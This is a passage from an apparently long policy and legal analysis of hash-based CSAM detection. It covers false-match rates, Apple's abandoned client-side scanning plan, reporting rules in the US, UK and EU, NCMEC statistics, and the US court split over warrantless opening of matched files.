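A company can reduce false alarms by ignoring an account until it has several matches. Let n be the number of photos in an innocent account, and let p now be the chance that any one of them falsely matches something on the list. If the errors are independent, the number of false matches in the account follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare events, with mean np. The chance of at least t false matches is:

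P(t or more) = 1 − the sum, for k from 0 to t − 1, of e^(−np) × (np)^k ÷ k!

For an account with 10,000 photos and a p of one in a million, np is 0.01. The results for different thresholds are:

| Matches needed to flag an account | Chance for one innocent account | Innocent accounts flagged per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 100 | about 10 million |
| 2 | about 1 in 20,000 | about 50,000 |
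| 3 | about 1 in 6 million | about 165 |
| 30 | less than 1 in 10^92 | none |

A system that flags an account after one match could put ten million innocent people under suspicion. Requiring 30 matches would practically eliminate wrongful flags, but the system would also miss an offender with 29 listed images.

The last row of the table depends on the assumption that errors are independent, which is weak because people take photos in sets. A parent who photographs a baby in the bath may take 40 nearly identical pictures in two minutes, and if one resembles a listed image, the others probably do too.

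By a rough calculation, a billion accounts of 10,000 photos each would produce about ten million false matches in total. If 1 per cent of those came from sets of 30 near-identical shots that all matched, about 3,300 innocent accounts would reach the threshold, whereas the formula predicts none.

### Why errors cluster

Several studies show that false matches are not spread evenly. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large dataset for training image generators, used pHash, an older and simpler function that inspired PDQ. It found groups of unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by a single bit because the pictures had the same layout. One group contained a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each a small object against a plain background.

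Kazempourradi and his colleagues found that nearly identical designs, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones, caused most of the false matches in their product catalogue. They set the threshold to allow one false match in ten million comparisons, then searched a collection of about 99,000 images for matches to 26,820 others, none of which belonged to it. At that rate, the search should produce about 265 false matches, and PDQ produced 267. The numbers are close partly because the threshold had been set on similar pictures. The calculation predicts the total but does not show that the errors fall mostly on a few kinds of picture.

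The most worrying results concern faces. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, a function Apple designed to find CSAM. NeuralHash produces a 96-bit code, so in theory someone would have to hash about 280 trillion images to find two different ones with the same code. Using unmanipulated photographs of faces, the researchers found several such pairs after about 65,000 images. With PhotoDNA, they found pairs close enough to count as matches after roughly 25,000 to 131,000 images, depending on the threshold. They report that Apple reproduced all their results.

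These experiments show that the theoretical figure can be wrong by a factor of billions when the pictures resemble one another, which may matter for family albums because they contain many faces. The experiments compared faces only with other faces, so they do not show how often an innocent photo would match a real list of abuse images.

This evidence casts doubt on official claims of accuracy. In 2023 the European Commission reported that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Farid, who did not explain how he arrived at it. Steinebach mentions a lower rate, less than 1 in a trillion, which he attributes to an NCMEC study. He suspects that this figure combines test results with mathematical assumptions.

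PhotoDNA may still make very few mistakes in practice, especially where companies set strict thresholds and check the results. But an error rate means little without the threshold, the length of the list and the kind of photos tested, and neither of these figures comes with all three details.

### Who builds the lists and who can check them

Even a perfect matching function will flag innocent people if the list is wrong. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, which used them voluntarily. It had also labelled more than 77.1 million files with details such as a child's estimated age.

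Hashing saves a great deal of effort because the same images are reported repeatedly. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, and fewer than half were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

Three reviews should catch a slip by one analyst, but they are less likely to catch a mistake that all the reviewers would make, such as taking a young-looking adult for a 16-year-old. If a picture is wrongly listed, up to 78 companies may act on the entry, and correct matching will flag every copy of the picture. Requiring several matches per account gives some protection, because few people will hold many wrongly listed pictures.

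NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a service for people who believe that explicit images of them from before they turned 18 may be online. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos. NCMEC gives the hashes of these files to participating platforms as a separate list.

The UK's equivalent is the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), which the Home Office developed. It holds millions of unique files, which come from police investigations rather than company reports. Software can check a phone against CAID in about 15 seconds, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The officer doing the scan sees an alert but not the image.

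Checking these lists from outside is difficult because a hash does not show an auditor what the picture contains, and few people may lawfully hold the originals. Publishing the hashes would help offenders find out which of their files police know about. Neither NCMEC's report nor the factsheet names an outside auditor, though this does not prove that nobody has checked the lists.

A workable audit would follow the pattern of Thiel's study. An approved body in another country, such as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, could draw a random sample of entries, examine the images, and publish the share that did not meet the legal definition. Companies that check matches before reporting them could also help, because their reviewers discover an error whenever a matched file turns out to be an innocent picture.

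Davis and Rosen described how Facebook shares hashes of terrorist propaganda with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. A hash match is weaker evidence of a crime for terrorist material than for abuse images. Almost anyone who has an abuse image is breaking the law, but section 58 of the Terrorism Act allows a person to keep a bomb manual if they have a reasonable excuse, and a hash match can't show whether they have one.

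### Apple's plan to check photos on the phone

Companies usually compare hashes on their own servers, so they must be able to read their customers' files. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the sender and recipient can read what passes between them. Client-side scanning instead checks files on the user's own device before they are encrypted or uploaded.

Apple presented a detailed design in 2021. It applied to photos that people were uploading to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage service, and would have worked like this:

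1. Apple obtains hashes of known CSAM from NCMEC and other child-safety organisations.
2. When a photo is due to go to iCloud, the phone computes its NeuralHash and compares it with the list.
3. The phone uploads the photo with an encrypted record of the result. Apple cannot read this record by itself, because each matching photo supplies only one piece of the key.
4. Once the account has enough matches, Apple can assemble the key and decrypt the matching material. The technique is called threshold secret sharing.
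5. A reviewer looks at the material and, if it is CSAM, Apple may report the user.

Apple said that it would start with a threshold of about 30 matches, and that the chance of wrongly identifying any given account was less than one in a trillion per year. If errors are independent, even a poor hash function could achieve this. With 10,000 photos and a threshold of 30, the chance stays below one in a trillion even if one in every 1,750 innocent photos matches the list. The threshold gives much less protection against the clusters of similar photos described above, for which the main protection would be the reviewer in the last step.

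Supporters saw the design as a compromise between child protection and privacy. Apple would learn nothing about the photos of people below the threshold, whereas a company that scans on its servers must be able to read everyone's files.

### Objections to client-side scanning

Fourteen computer scientists and security specialists, among them Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, set out the case against the idea in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). They argued that it would create serious risks for everyone's privacy and security while giving police only doubtful help. Their main objections were:

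- Scanning on the device removes a boundary. A company that checks its servers examines what customers have given it, while software on a phone can examine what they have kept to themselves.
- The software will look for whatever is on the list. A government could demand that Apple add other material, and neither the phone nor its owner could tell from the hashes what had changed.
- The scanner would be on every phone, where criminals and hostile states could study it and look for ways to defeat or misuse it.

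The second objection, that the search could be widened, is the hardest to answer. Apple chose to search only for CSAM, and only in photos on their way to iCloud, but the technology did not prevent a wider search. Critics feared that governments would use similar systems to find political dissent, or to identify whistleblowers and journalists. Apple promised to refuse government demands to widen the search, but a company subject to a country's laws cannot always keep such a promise. An independent audit of the list would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the same government could also change the rules for the audit.

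The third objection gained support within weeks, when researchers extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and showed that they could force false matches. Even if these objections are right, Apple's system could still have found offenders. Many of the criminal cases that begin with a platform's report involve people who stored known abuse images in ordinary cloud accounts.

Apple postponed the plan after strong criticism and later withdrew it. Proposals for similar scanning in the European Union and the United Kingdom have kept the debate going. NeuralHash is still installed on Apple's devices, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, and Apple has not disclosed what it is for.

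## Scanning and reporting by platforms

Apple could drop its plan because American law lets each company choose whether to look for abuse images. British rules push some services to search, while EU law forbids companies from scanning private messages except under a temporary permission. Many CSAM investigations begin with a company's report, so these rules strongly affect what police find out.

### The duty to report in the United States

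Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online providers to report apparent CSAM offences on their services to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of them. It does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such offences. A provider can therefore comply whether it checks every upload against NCMEC's list or never searches at all, provided that it reports what it learns.

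This gives a reluctant company a reason not to look. But a duty to search could endanger prosecutions. The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and often requires a warrant, binds only the government and those who act for it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches even where federal rules merely allowed the tests, because the government had strongly encouraged them and wanted to share the results. If Congress ordered companies to scan, a defendant could argue that the company had searched his account on the government's behalf, without a warrant or any reason to suspect him. A judge who agreed might exclude the file and any evidence the police had found by following it up.

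Federal appeals courts applied this reasoning to the internet company AOL in *United States v. Richardson* (2010) and *United States v. Stevenson* (2013). Both courts held that the duty to report did not make AOL a government agent, since AOL had chosen to scan. Prosecutors can strengthen this argument by showing that a company scans for its own business reasons, such as keeping its customers. Defendants reply that scanning is less voluntary than it appears, because companies face fines if they fail to report and receive legal protection if they do, and NCMEC supplies the hashes. Courts have mostly rejected this argument, and the strongest reason to reject it is that companies face no penalty under the section for declining to scan.

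Congress kept this arrangement when it passed the REPORT Act in May 2024, but made the duty to report wider and the penalties heavier:

- Companies must now also report child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means contacting a child online in order to commit a sexual offence.
- The maximum fine for a first failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for companies with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. For a repeated failure, it rose from $300,000 to $1 million or $850,000.
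- Companies must keep the contents of a report for a year instead of 90 days.

The longer period helps detectives who receive a report months after the company sent it. A company can still be fined only on proof that it failed to report "knowingly and willfully", so a careless company runs little risk of a fine. Congress also lets companies decide what to include in a report, and some reports are useless as a result.

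### From an upload in Leeds to a police force

Suppose a man in Leeds uploads a known abuse image to an American cloud-storage service, and the service's software matches it to NCMEC's list. An employee may open the image to check it before the company files a CyberTip. A good CyberTip contains the image, the man's username and email address, the time of the upload, and the IP address that identified his internet connection. The company will usually close the account, and it must preserve what it reported.

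NCMEC's systems recognise the image from earlier reports, and its staff look for signs that a child is in immediate danger. In 2025 they escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent, about one in 400.

The IP address points to the United Kingdom, so NCMEC sends the report to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which deals with serious and organised crime. NCMEC shares reports with police through a case management tool that lets them sort reports by priority and pass them on. British investigators ask the internet provider which customer was using the address at that moment. The provider identifies a household in Leeds, and the local force can apply for a warrant to search it.

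If the man lived in Ohio, NCMEC would make the report available to the state's Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force, one of a network of police units that specialise in these offences. When NCMEC knows only that the user is somewhere in the United States, it gives the report to federal agencies, as it did with 153,000 reports in 2025.

Each stage depends on the details in the original report. If the report has no IP address or other clue to location, NCMEC doesn't know which police force to contact.

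### What NCMEC's figures count

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Companies submitted all but about 170,000 of the reports. These totals do not count crimes or offenders, though they are often quoted as a measure of abuse. One person may generate dozens of reports, and a single report may concern a video that thousands of people have forwarded. Of the 26.3 million videos that companies submitted, only 28 per cent were unique.

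The totals also depend heavily on a few companies. More than 2,000 have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 sent a report in 2025, and five accounted for more than 75 per cent of the reports. If one of the five changed its software or encrypted its messages, the total could fall by millions even if offenders behaved the same way. Changes in how reports are counted can also lower the total. Annual reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had begun to let companies combine reports about the same viral image.

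Reports of enticement rose by 158 per cent in 2025, to 1.4 million, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323 per cent. NCMEC attributes both rises partly to the REPORT Act, so they probably reflect the new duty to report as well as any increase in crime.

About 77 per cent of the 2025 reports involved uploads by users outside the United States, 9 per cent involved users inside it, and the location of the other 14 per cent was unknown. A US law for American companies therefore supplies evidence mostly to foreign police. NCMEC also found that more than 10 per cent of industry reports lacked enough information to show where the offence had occurred. It named 12 companies, including Grindr, Zoom and X.AI, that left out this information in more than half their reports.

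NCMEC divides reports into two categories. A referral usually includes details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. An informational report contains too little for police to act on, or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. In 2025, NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports. The total of 23.3 million is two million more than the number of reports it received.

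NCMEC does not explain the difference in its annual summary. It may have counted reports twice when it sent them to police in two countries, or included reports that arrived in late 2024. Until NCMEC clarifies this, the 88 per cent found by dividing 18.8 million by 21.3 million is not a reliable estimate of the share of reports that were good enough for police to use.

### Amazon's reports about AI training data

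Reports connected with generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after detecting suspected CSAM in data for training AI models. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, Amazon's reports contained no actionable information.

The likely reason is that training data isn't linked to a suspect. A cloud-storage company that finds an image knows whose account it is in. A company that has collected millions of images from elsewhere may know only that one of them matches a list, unless it recorded where each came from. Section 2258A requires a company to report an apparent offence it knows of but leaves the details to its discretion, so Amazon could meet its duty with reports that police could not follow up.

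It would be unfair to criticise Amazon for checking its training data, since a developer that never checked would have had nothing to report. But NCMEC still had to receive Amazon's reports, which made up about 5 per cent of its total for the year and could account for up to half of the industry reports that lacked a location. NCMEC says reports from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI improved in early 2026. Better information lets NCMEC refer a case to police or ask the site hosting an image to remove it.

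The remaining AI reports also need care. NCMEC says more than 182,000 involved offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM. Its breakdown shows what these were:

| What companies reported in 2025 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt in an attempt to generate it | more than 30,000 |
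| Users who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |

The last group makes up about 80 per cent of the total. Someone who gives an abuse image to an AI service has very probably committed an offence by possessing it, but without a prompt it is harder to tell what they wanted the service to do. Another 133,000 reports mentioned AI without enough detail to show how anyone had used it.

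Companies also seldom identify AI-generated material themselves. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies marked just over 11,000.

### The UK's duty to report to the National Crime Agency

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 created a reporting duty, and regulations made in 2026 set out how it works. According to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*, services on which users share content must register with the National Crime Agency (NCA) through an online portal and appoint an administrator as a point of contact. They must report detected but unreported child sexual exploitation and abuse content. Under the Act, content does not count as unreported if the company's arrangements for reporting to a foreign body already cover it, so an American company that reports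 a UK user's content to NCMEC does not have to report it to the NCA as well.

The British regulations are stricter than section 2258A about what a report must contain. A company must include details of the content, the time of the upload, relevant IP addresses and account data. It must also give each report one of three priority levels, which determine how quickly the report has to be sent. It must keep the content and user data for a year and the report's reference number for five. The maximum penalty is £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Under these rules, 1.1 million reports with no useful details would have been difficult to defend, although a company cannot supply an IP address it never had.

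The duty covers what a company detects, as in the United States, but Ofcom also expects some services to search for CSAM. Its December 2024 codes of practice on illegal content recommend hash matching. The recommendation applies to large services with a medium or high risk of hosting such images, to smaller high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users, and to high-risk file-storage and file-sharing services of any size. A company may use other methods, but it must then be able to show that they meet its safety duties.

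Compulsory scanning is less likely to endanger prosecutions in Britain than in the United States. English judges may exclude evidence that police obtained unfairly, but English law has no rule like the Fourth Amendment's that makes a company's compulsory scan an unlawful search by the state.

Ofcom's recommendation does not cover private messages, whether or not a service encrypts them, because the Act does not allow the codes to recommend scanning content that users communicate privately. Section 121 separately allows Ofcom to order a particular service to use accredited technology to find CSAM in private messages, or to make its best efforts to develop such technology. Ofcom must first obtain a report from a skilled person, and the technology must meet minimum accuracy standards that ministers have approved.

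Section 121 was the most disputed part of the Act. The messaging service Signal said it would leave the UK rather than weaken its encryption. Children's charities replied that without this power a company could avoid responsibility for abuse on its service by encrypting everything. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue an order only where technically feasible. The statement eased the dispute but did not settle it, because the power remains in the Act and engineers and ministers may disagree about what is feasible.

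### The EU's temporary permission to scan

Since December 2020, the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, has covered webmail and messaging apps. Unlike in the United States, a company that scans private messages there for CSAM therefore needs an exemption, called a derogation. Legislators passed a temporary one in 2021 and extended it until 3 April 2026, because they expected to replace it with a permanent law.

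In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a two-year extension. On 11 March 2026 Parliament voted 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for a shorter and narrower one, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. Members wanted companies to look only for known material and for files that a user or a trusted organisation had flagged. They also wanted to limit scanning to people whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected, and to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Birgit Sippel, the German member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, argued that only a limited law would survive a challenge in court.

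National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, supported the Commission's text without amendment. The talks failed on 16 March, Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the Parliament release *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Most members had wanted some extension, but no version remained that both sides accepted.

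The permission to scan lapsed after 3 April. Europol's director had warned that this would seriously harm investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. The EPP Group, the largest in Parliament, claimed in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that police were missing as many as 55,000 reports a day. The group did not account for companies that kept scanning. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, an article on the German digital-rights news site Netzpolitik, reported that some large firms did so although it had become illegal.

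The Council then sent its own version back to Parliament for a second reading. At that stage, Parliament can reject or amend the text only by an absolute majority of all its members, currently 360 votes, so an absent member in effect helps it to pass. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject it, 276 voted against rejecting it and 17 abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. The motion fell 46 votes short, and the law survived.

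European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected in *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026) that the vote took place in the last session before the summer, under an urgent procedure that bypassed the responsible committee. The EPP Group defended the permission as "a vital emergency measure". The procedure was lawful, but it gives the law a weak claim to Parliament's support.

Parliament's amendment to exclude encryption passed with 360 votes. Amendments to ban scanning for unknown material and for grooming narrowly failed, with 345 and 346 votes by EDRi's count. The Council accepted the encryption amendment on 23 July. France consented so that reporting could resume, but called the wording "very broad" in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The permission has applied since 31 July 2026 and ends on 3 April 2028.

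The new law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" cover messages that a phone has not yet encrypted, so companies cannot rely on the law for client-side scanning.

For other messages, a company may report a match with a verified list without an employee checking it first. A person must confirm unknown material or suspected grooming before the company reports it. The company must tell users that it scans and let them complain. It must delete the data within 12 months of finding the material, whereas American companies must keep the data for at least 12 months after reporting.

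Companies must also publish their error rates, with the first reports due by the end of January 2027. The law does not expressly require them to publish match thresholds or the length of the lists they use, so outsiders may struggle to interpret the error rates.

### The proposed permanent regulation

The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022, and critics soon named it "Chat Control". It would have let authorities order companies to search their users' messages, including encrypted ones. Parliament and the Council both rejected scanning of encrypted messages, but Meister describes how they still disagree about the rest:

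| Institution | Would companies have to scan? | Whose content? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission (original proposal) | Yes | All users of a service |
| Parliament | Yes | Suspects or groups of suspects |
| Council | No, but they could choose to | All users |

Parliament would make scanning compulsory but aim it at few people, while the Council would keep it voluntary, though it may affect everyone. Governments doubt that Parliament's plan would help much, because police can already ask a company for a suspect's data. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that they also fear detections would fall if scanning applied only to individuals. This objection is serious because a platform's match is often the first reason police suspect someone.

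Parliament's negotiators rely mainly on legal arguments. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member who represents the Greens in the talks, said in Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) that courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance. The Council's own legal service also regards scanning private communications without suspicion as unlawful.

More than 600 scientists from 34 countries took Parliament's side in an open letter that TechRadar's *Chat Control* reported in December. They cited the research on false matches in perceptual hashing and argued that nobody can yet build a detector for unknown material or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a service carrying a billion innocent messages a day would flag ten million. The interim law would require a person to check each one before the company reported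 it.

The scientists' objection is much weaker for known images, because companies can combine strict thresholds with review. The IWF's Hannah Swirsky told TechRadar that looking only at individual suspects is a mistake given the scale of the problem. Her colleague Dan Sexton has dismissed objections like the scientists' as "misconceptions" about how detection works.

A trilogue, a round of talks between the three institutions, produced agreement on 29 September only on the tasks of a new EU Centre, which would search public content for abuse material. The Irish government, which chairs the Council until the end of December, then tried to break the deadlock. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, also on Netzpolitik, a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary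 scanning. Negotiators had provisionally agreed in the spring to exclude encrypted content. The German Bar Association warned that the change could allow client-side scanning.

The leaked proposals also raised the possibility of combining permanent voluntary scanning with wider compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German campaign group, called the idea ridiculous because it offered both mass and targeted surveillance when the dispute was over which to allow.

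The IWF wants a quick agreement and told the Irish government on 2 December that "children's safety online is at risk" without one (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The negotiators hope to finish at another trilogue, scheduled for 8 December 2026, but they still had major disagreements on 2 December. If they fail, the talks will continue under Lithuania, which takes over the chair in January, and the negotiators will have until the interim permission expires in April 2028.

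## When police may open a reported file without a warrant

American companies may report a matched file before any employee has looked at it, so a police officer is often the first person to open it. Courts must decide whether opening the file is a new search, which would usually require a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, or only repeats what the company has already done.

*United States v. Johnson* (Judges Pan and Randolph, 2026) describes a typical case. In October 2020 Google's software matched videos in Stephen Johnson's Google Drive account to known CSAM and sent 19 reports to NCMEC. Nobody at Google had opened the files, and NCMEC's computers passed them on automatically. Thomas Sullivan, a detective in Washington, D.C., opened three or four of the videos and saw that they showed abuse. Johnson argued that Sullivan had needed a warrant, and that the court should exclude those files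 and everything police found by following them up.

### The private-search doctrine

If a courier's employee opens a customer's parcel and calls the police, the private-search doctrine lets officers repeat that search without a warrant, but they may not go beyond it. The U.S. Supreme Court set these limits in two cases about parcels.

In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a carrier delivered a shipment of obscene films to the wrong recipient. The boxes had explicit descriptions on them, and someone held a film up to the light but could not make out what it showed. FBI agents then played the films on a projector without a warrant. The Court held that the agents had gone beyond the private search, because nobody had watched the films before the agents did.

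In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged package and found a tube containing bags of white powder. They put everything back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent reopened the package and tested a trace of the powder, which was cocaine. The Court held that the agent could lawfully reopen the package because there was "a virtual certainty that nothing else of significance" was inside. It also allowed the test, because the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in that.

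The doctrine also depends on who counts as a private party. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software flagged one of an email's four attachments as a match, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch that NCMEC was a government body or at least acted as the government's agent. Its analyst had exceeded AOL's search by opening the email and three attachments that AOL had not examined. If no private party has viewed a file, NCMEC's opening it therefore does not remove the need for a warrant.

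### The case for letting police look

In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to allow a detective to open a matched file that no employee had viewed. It compared opening the file to the drug test in *Jacobsen*, because the detective could only confirm what the match had indicated. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Miller* (2020), reasoning that a computer compares two files more thoroughly than a person, who would not inspect every pixel.

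Judge Newsom (2026), in *United States v. Brillhart*, adopted this view for the Eleventh Circuit in July. Google had reported four files from Richard Brillhart's email accounts, three that its staff had looked at and one that its software had matched. Newsom pointed out that a person had made the important decision about the fourth file, because an employee had once examined an identical file, classified it and added its hash to the list. The software saved a second employee from reaching the same conclusion, so an officer who opened Brillhart's copy would learn nothing new of significance.

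The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached the same result in January 2026 in *State v. Gasper* (text on FindLaw), a case about a 16-second video that Snapchat's software had flagged. According to Police1's *Is nongovernmental AI searching a private search?*, the trial judge had excluded the evidence because no Snapchat employee had watched the video, but the higher courts disagreed.

### The case for requiring a warrant

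The Ninth Circuit, in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), and the Second Circuit, in *United States v. Maher* (2024), held that police need a warrant. The Fourth Circuit joined them in March 2026 in *United States v. Lowers*. Judge Thacker's majority opinion held that a Virginia detective had violated the Fourth Amendment by opening three of Nico Lowers's files without a warrant, but it let his conviction stand. Judge King agreed that the conviction should stand but would have followed the Fifth and Sixth Circuits on the warrant question.

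The two sides disagree about what a hash is. Thacker compared a digital file to a sealed envelope and a hash to a serial number, which does not describe what is inside. An officer who opens the file learns things that the hash does not contain, much as the FBI agents in *Walter* learned more than they had from the labels. Newsom replied that a label is someone's description, but a computer calculates a hash from the same data that makes up the picture. He overstated this when he wrote that the hash "is the content", because nobody can reconstruct a picture from 32 characters. His better point was that the company also sends its reviewer's classification of the identical file, so police already know roughly what they will see.

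They also disagree about whose file the company examined. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so Lowers could not have objected to a search of a stranger's account. Thacker concluded that Google's inspection of a stranger's copy therefore could not take away Lowers's privacy in his own. The symmetry is appealing, but the argument is not entirely convincing, because a suspect most wants to hide that he has the file, and the company discovered that as a private party when its software found the match.

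The possibility of a mistaken classification is a stronger argument for a warrant, because an officer who opens a wrongly listed file may be looking at a lawful private photograph. Even a perfect match repeats any error made by the person who first reviewed the image. Companies must report "apparent" CSAM, a term that Thacker read as including doubtful cases. She cited *United States v. Holmes* (2024), in which Facebook reported a match that did not meet the federal definition and an FBI agent opened the two images without a warrant.

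The outcome can also depend on what prosecutors prove. In *Lowers*, prosecutors told the trial judge that he did not need to hold a hearing. On appeal, their lawyer claimed that the chance of a false match was less than one in 9.2 quintillion, but admitted that no expert had testified to this. The Fourth Circuit held that the government must prove that the software is reliable, while the Sixth had expected the defendant to prove it unreliable. In *Brillhart*, prosecutors did call witnesses on hashing, and Newsom relied on their evidence.

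### How the split now stands

Three federal appeals courts allow police to open an unviewed match without a warrant, and three require one. Each court's ruling binds federal trial courts only in the states it covers.

| Court | Case | Warrant needed? | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit (including Texas) | *Reddick*, 2018 | No | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit (including Ohio) | *Miller*, 2020 | No | Yes |
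| Ninth Circuit (including California) | *Wilson*, 2021 | Yes | No |
| Second Circuit (including New York) | *Maher*, 2024 | Yes | Yes, because the officer acted in good faith |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | *Gasper*, January 2026 | No | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit (including Virginia) | *Lowers*, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, because the link to the search was too weak |
| Eleventh Circuit (including Florida) | *Brillhart*, July 2026 | No | Yes |
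| D.C. Circuit | *Johnson*, July 2026 | Not decided | Yes, because the officer relied on a judge |

The D.C. Circuit avoided the question in *Johnson* partly because the matches may not have been exact. Google's video software flags a file if any part of it matches a listed video, even if someone has modified the footage or mixed it with other material. An officer who plays such a file may see scenes that no Google employee has reviewed. Pan knew of no court that had applied the private-search doctrine to an inexact match. The Wisconsin ruling comes close, because Snapchat used PhotoDNA, which is designed to recognise altered copies. "Virtual certainty" is harder to claim for a perceptual match, because its accuracy depends on the threshold the company chose.

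Judge Randolph would have decided *Johnson* on a different ground. Google had told its customers that it might scan for illegal content, so in his view Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these files. The Fourth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Lowers*. Thacker wrote that a hotel guest knows housekeeping will come in but does not expect the police to enter and search the room without a warrant.

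This disagreement became more important on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about phone location data. The Court said that people do not give up their privacy against the government just by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Randolph answered that storing CSAM is not one of those ordinary things. But Google's terms cover every file in an account, and police do not know that a file is illegal until they open it or rely on the match.

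Two defendants have asked the Supreme Court to hear their cases. Michael Gasper petitioned in April 2026, and Wisconsin at first chose not to respond. According to the docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026), the Court asked the state for a response on 8 May, which is usually a sign that at least one justice is interested. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), Wisconsin acknowledged that courts were divided on the issue but argued that Gasper's case was not yet final and that winning might make no practical difference to him.

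The second defendant, Adam Blocker, lost in the Seventh Circuit in May. In October his lawyers filed a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2026), asking whether, after *Chatrie*, accepting a company's terms of service can authorise a warrantless government search. The lower courts were still divided at that point.

### The same file in Ohio and Virginia

Suppose two men, one in Ohio and one in Virginia, upload the same known image to the same service. The software matches both copies exactly, and no employee opens either.

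The detective in Ohio can open the file as soon as it arrives. She describes the image in a sworn statement and asks a judge for a warrant to search the man's account, and later his home.

The detective in Virginia has more to do:

1. She checks whether the report says that anyone at the company viewed this copy. If someone did, she can open it too.
2. If nobody did, she writes a statement explaining the match, how the company built its list and why its software is reliable.
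3. A judge decides whether this gives probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the file is evidence of a crime, and issues a warrant to open it.
4. She opens the file and applies for warrants to search the account and the home.

An officer may be able to skip opening the file and apply directly for a warrant to search the account. In *Maher*, the Second Circuit said that a hash match "may well have established probable cause".

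The extra warrant need not slow a case much. The company already has a copy of the file that the suspect cannot destroy, and police can act without a warrant in an emergency, such as when a child is in immediate danger. In *Lowers*, the report went to the wrong county and sat there for about half a year before anyone looked at it, so a day spent on a warrant would have made little difference. The burden is greater across a whole police force, because Google alone sent NCMEC 547,875 reports in 2020, although many reports concern users abroad.

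If the Virginia detective opens the file before getting a required warrant, the suspect can ask the court to exclude the file and any evidence it led to. Judges often refuse, because exclusion is meant to deter police misconduct. Under the good-faith exception, from *United States v. Leon* (1984), prosecutors may use the evidence if an officer reasonably relied on a warrant that a judge should not have issued. Courts have extended the exception to other reasonable mistakes about the law, and the court in *Maher* relied on it to uphold the conviction.

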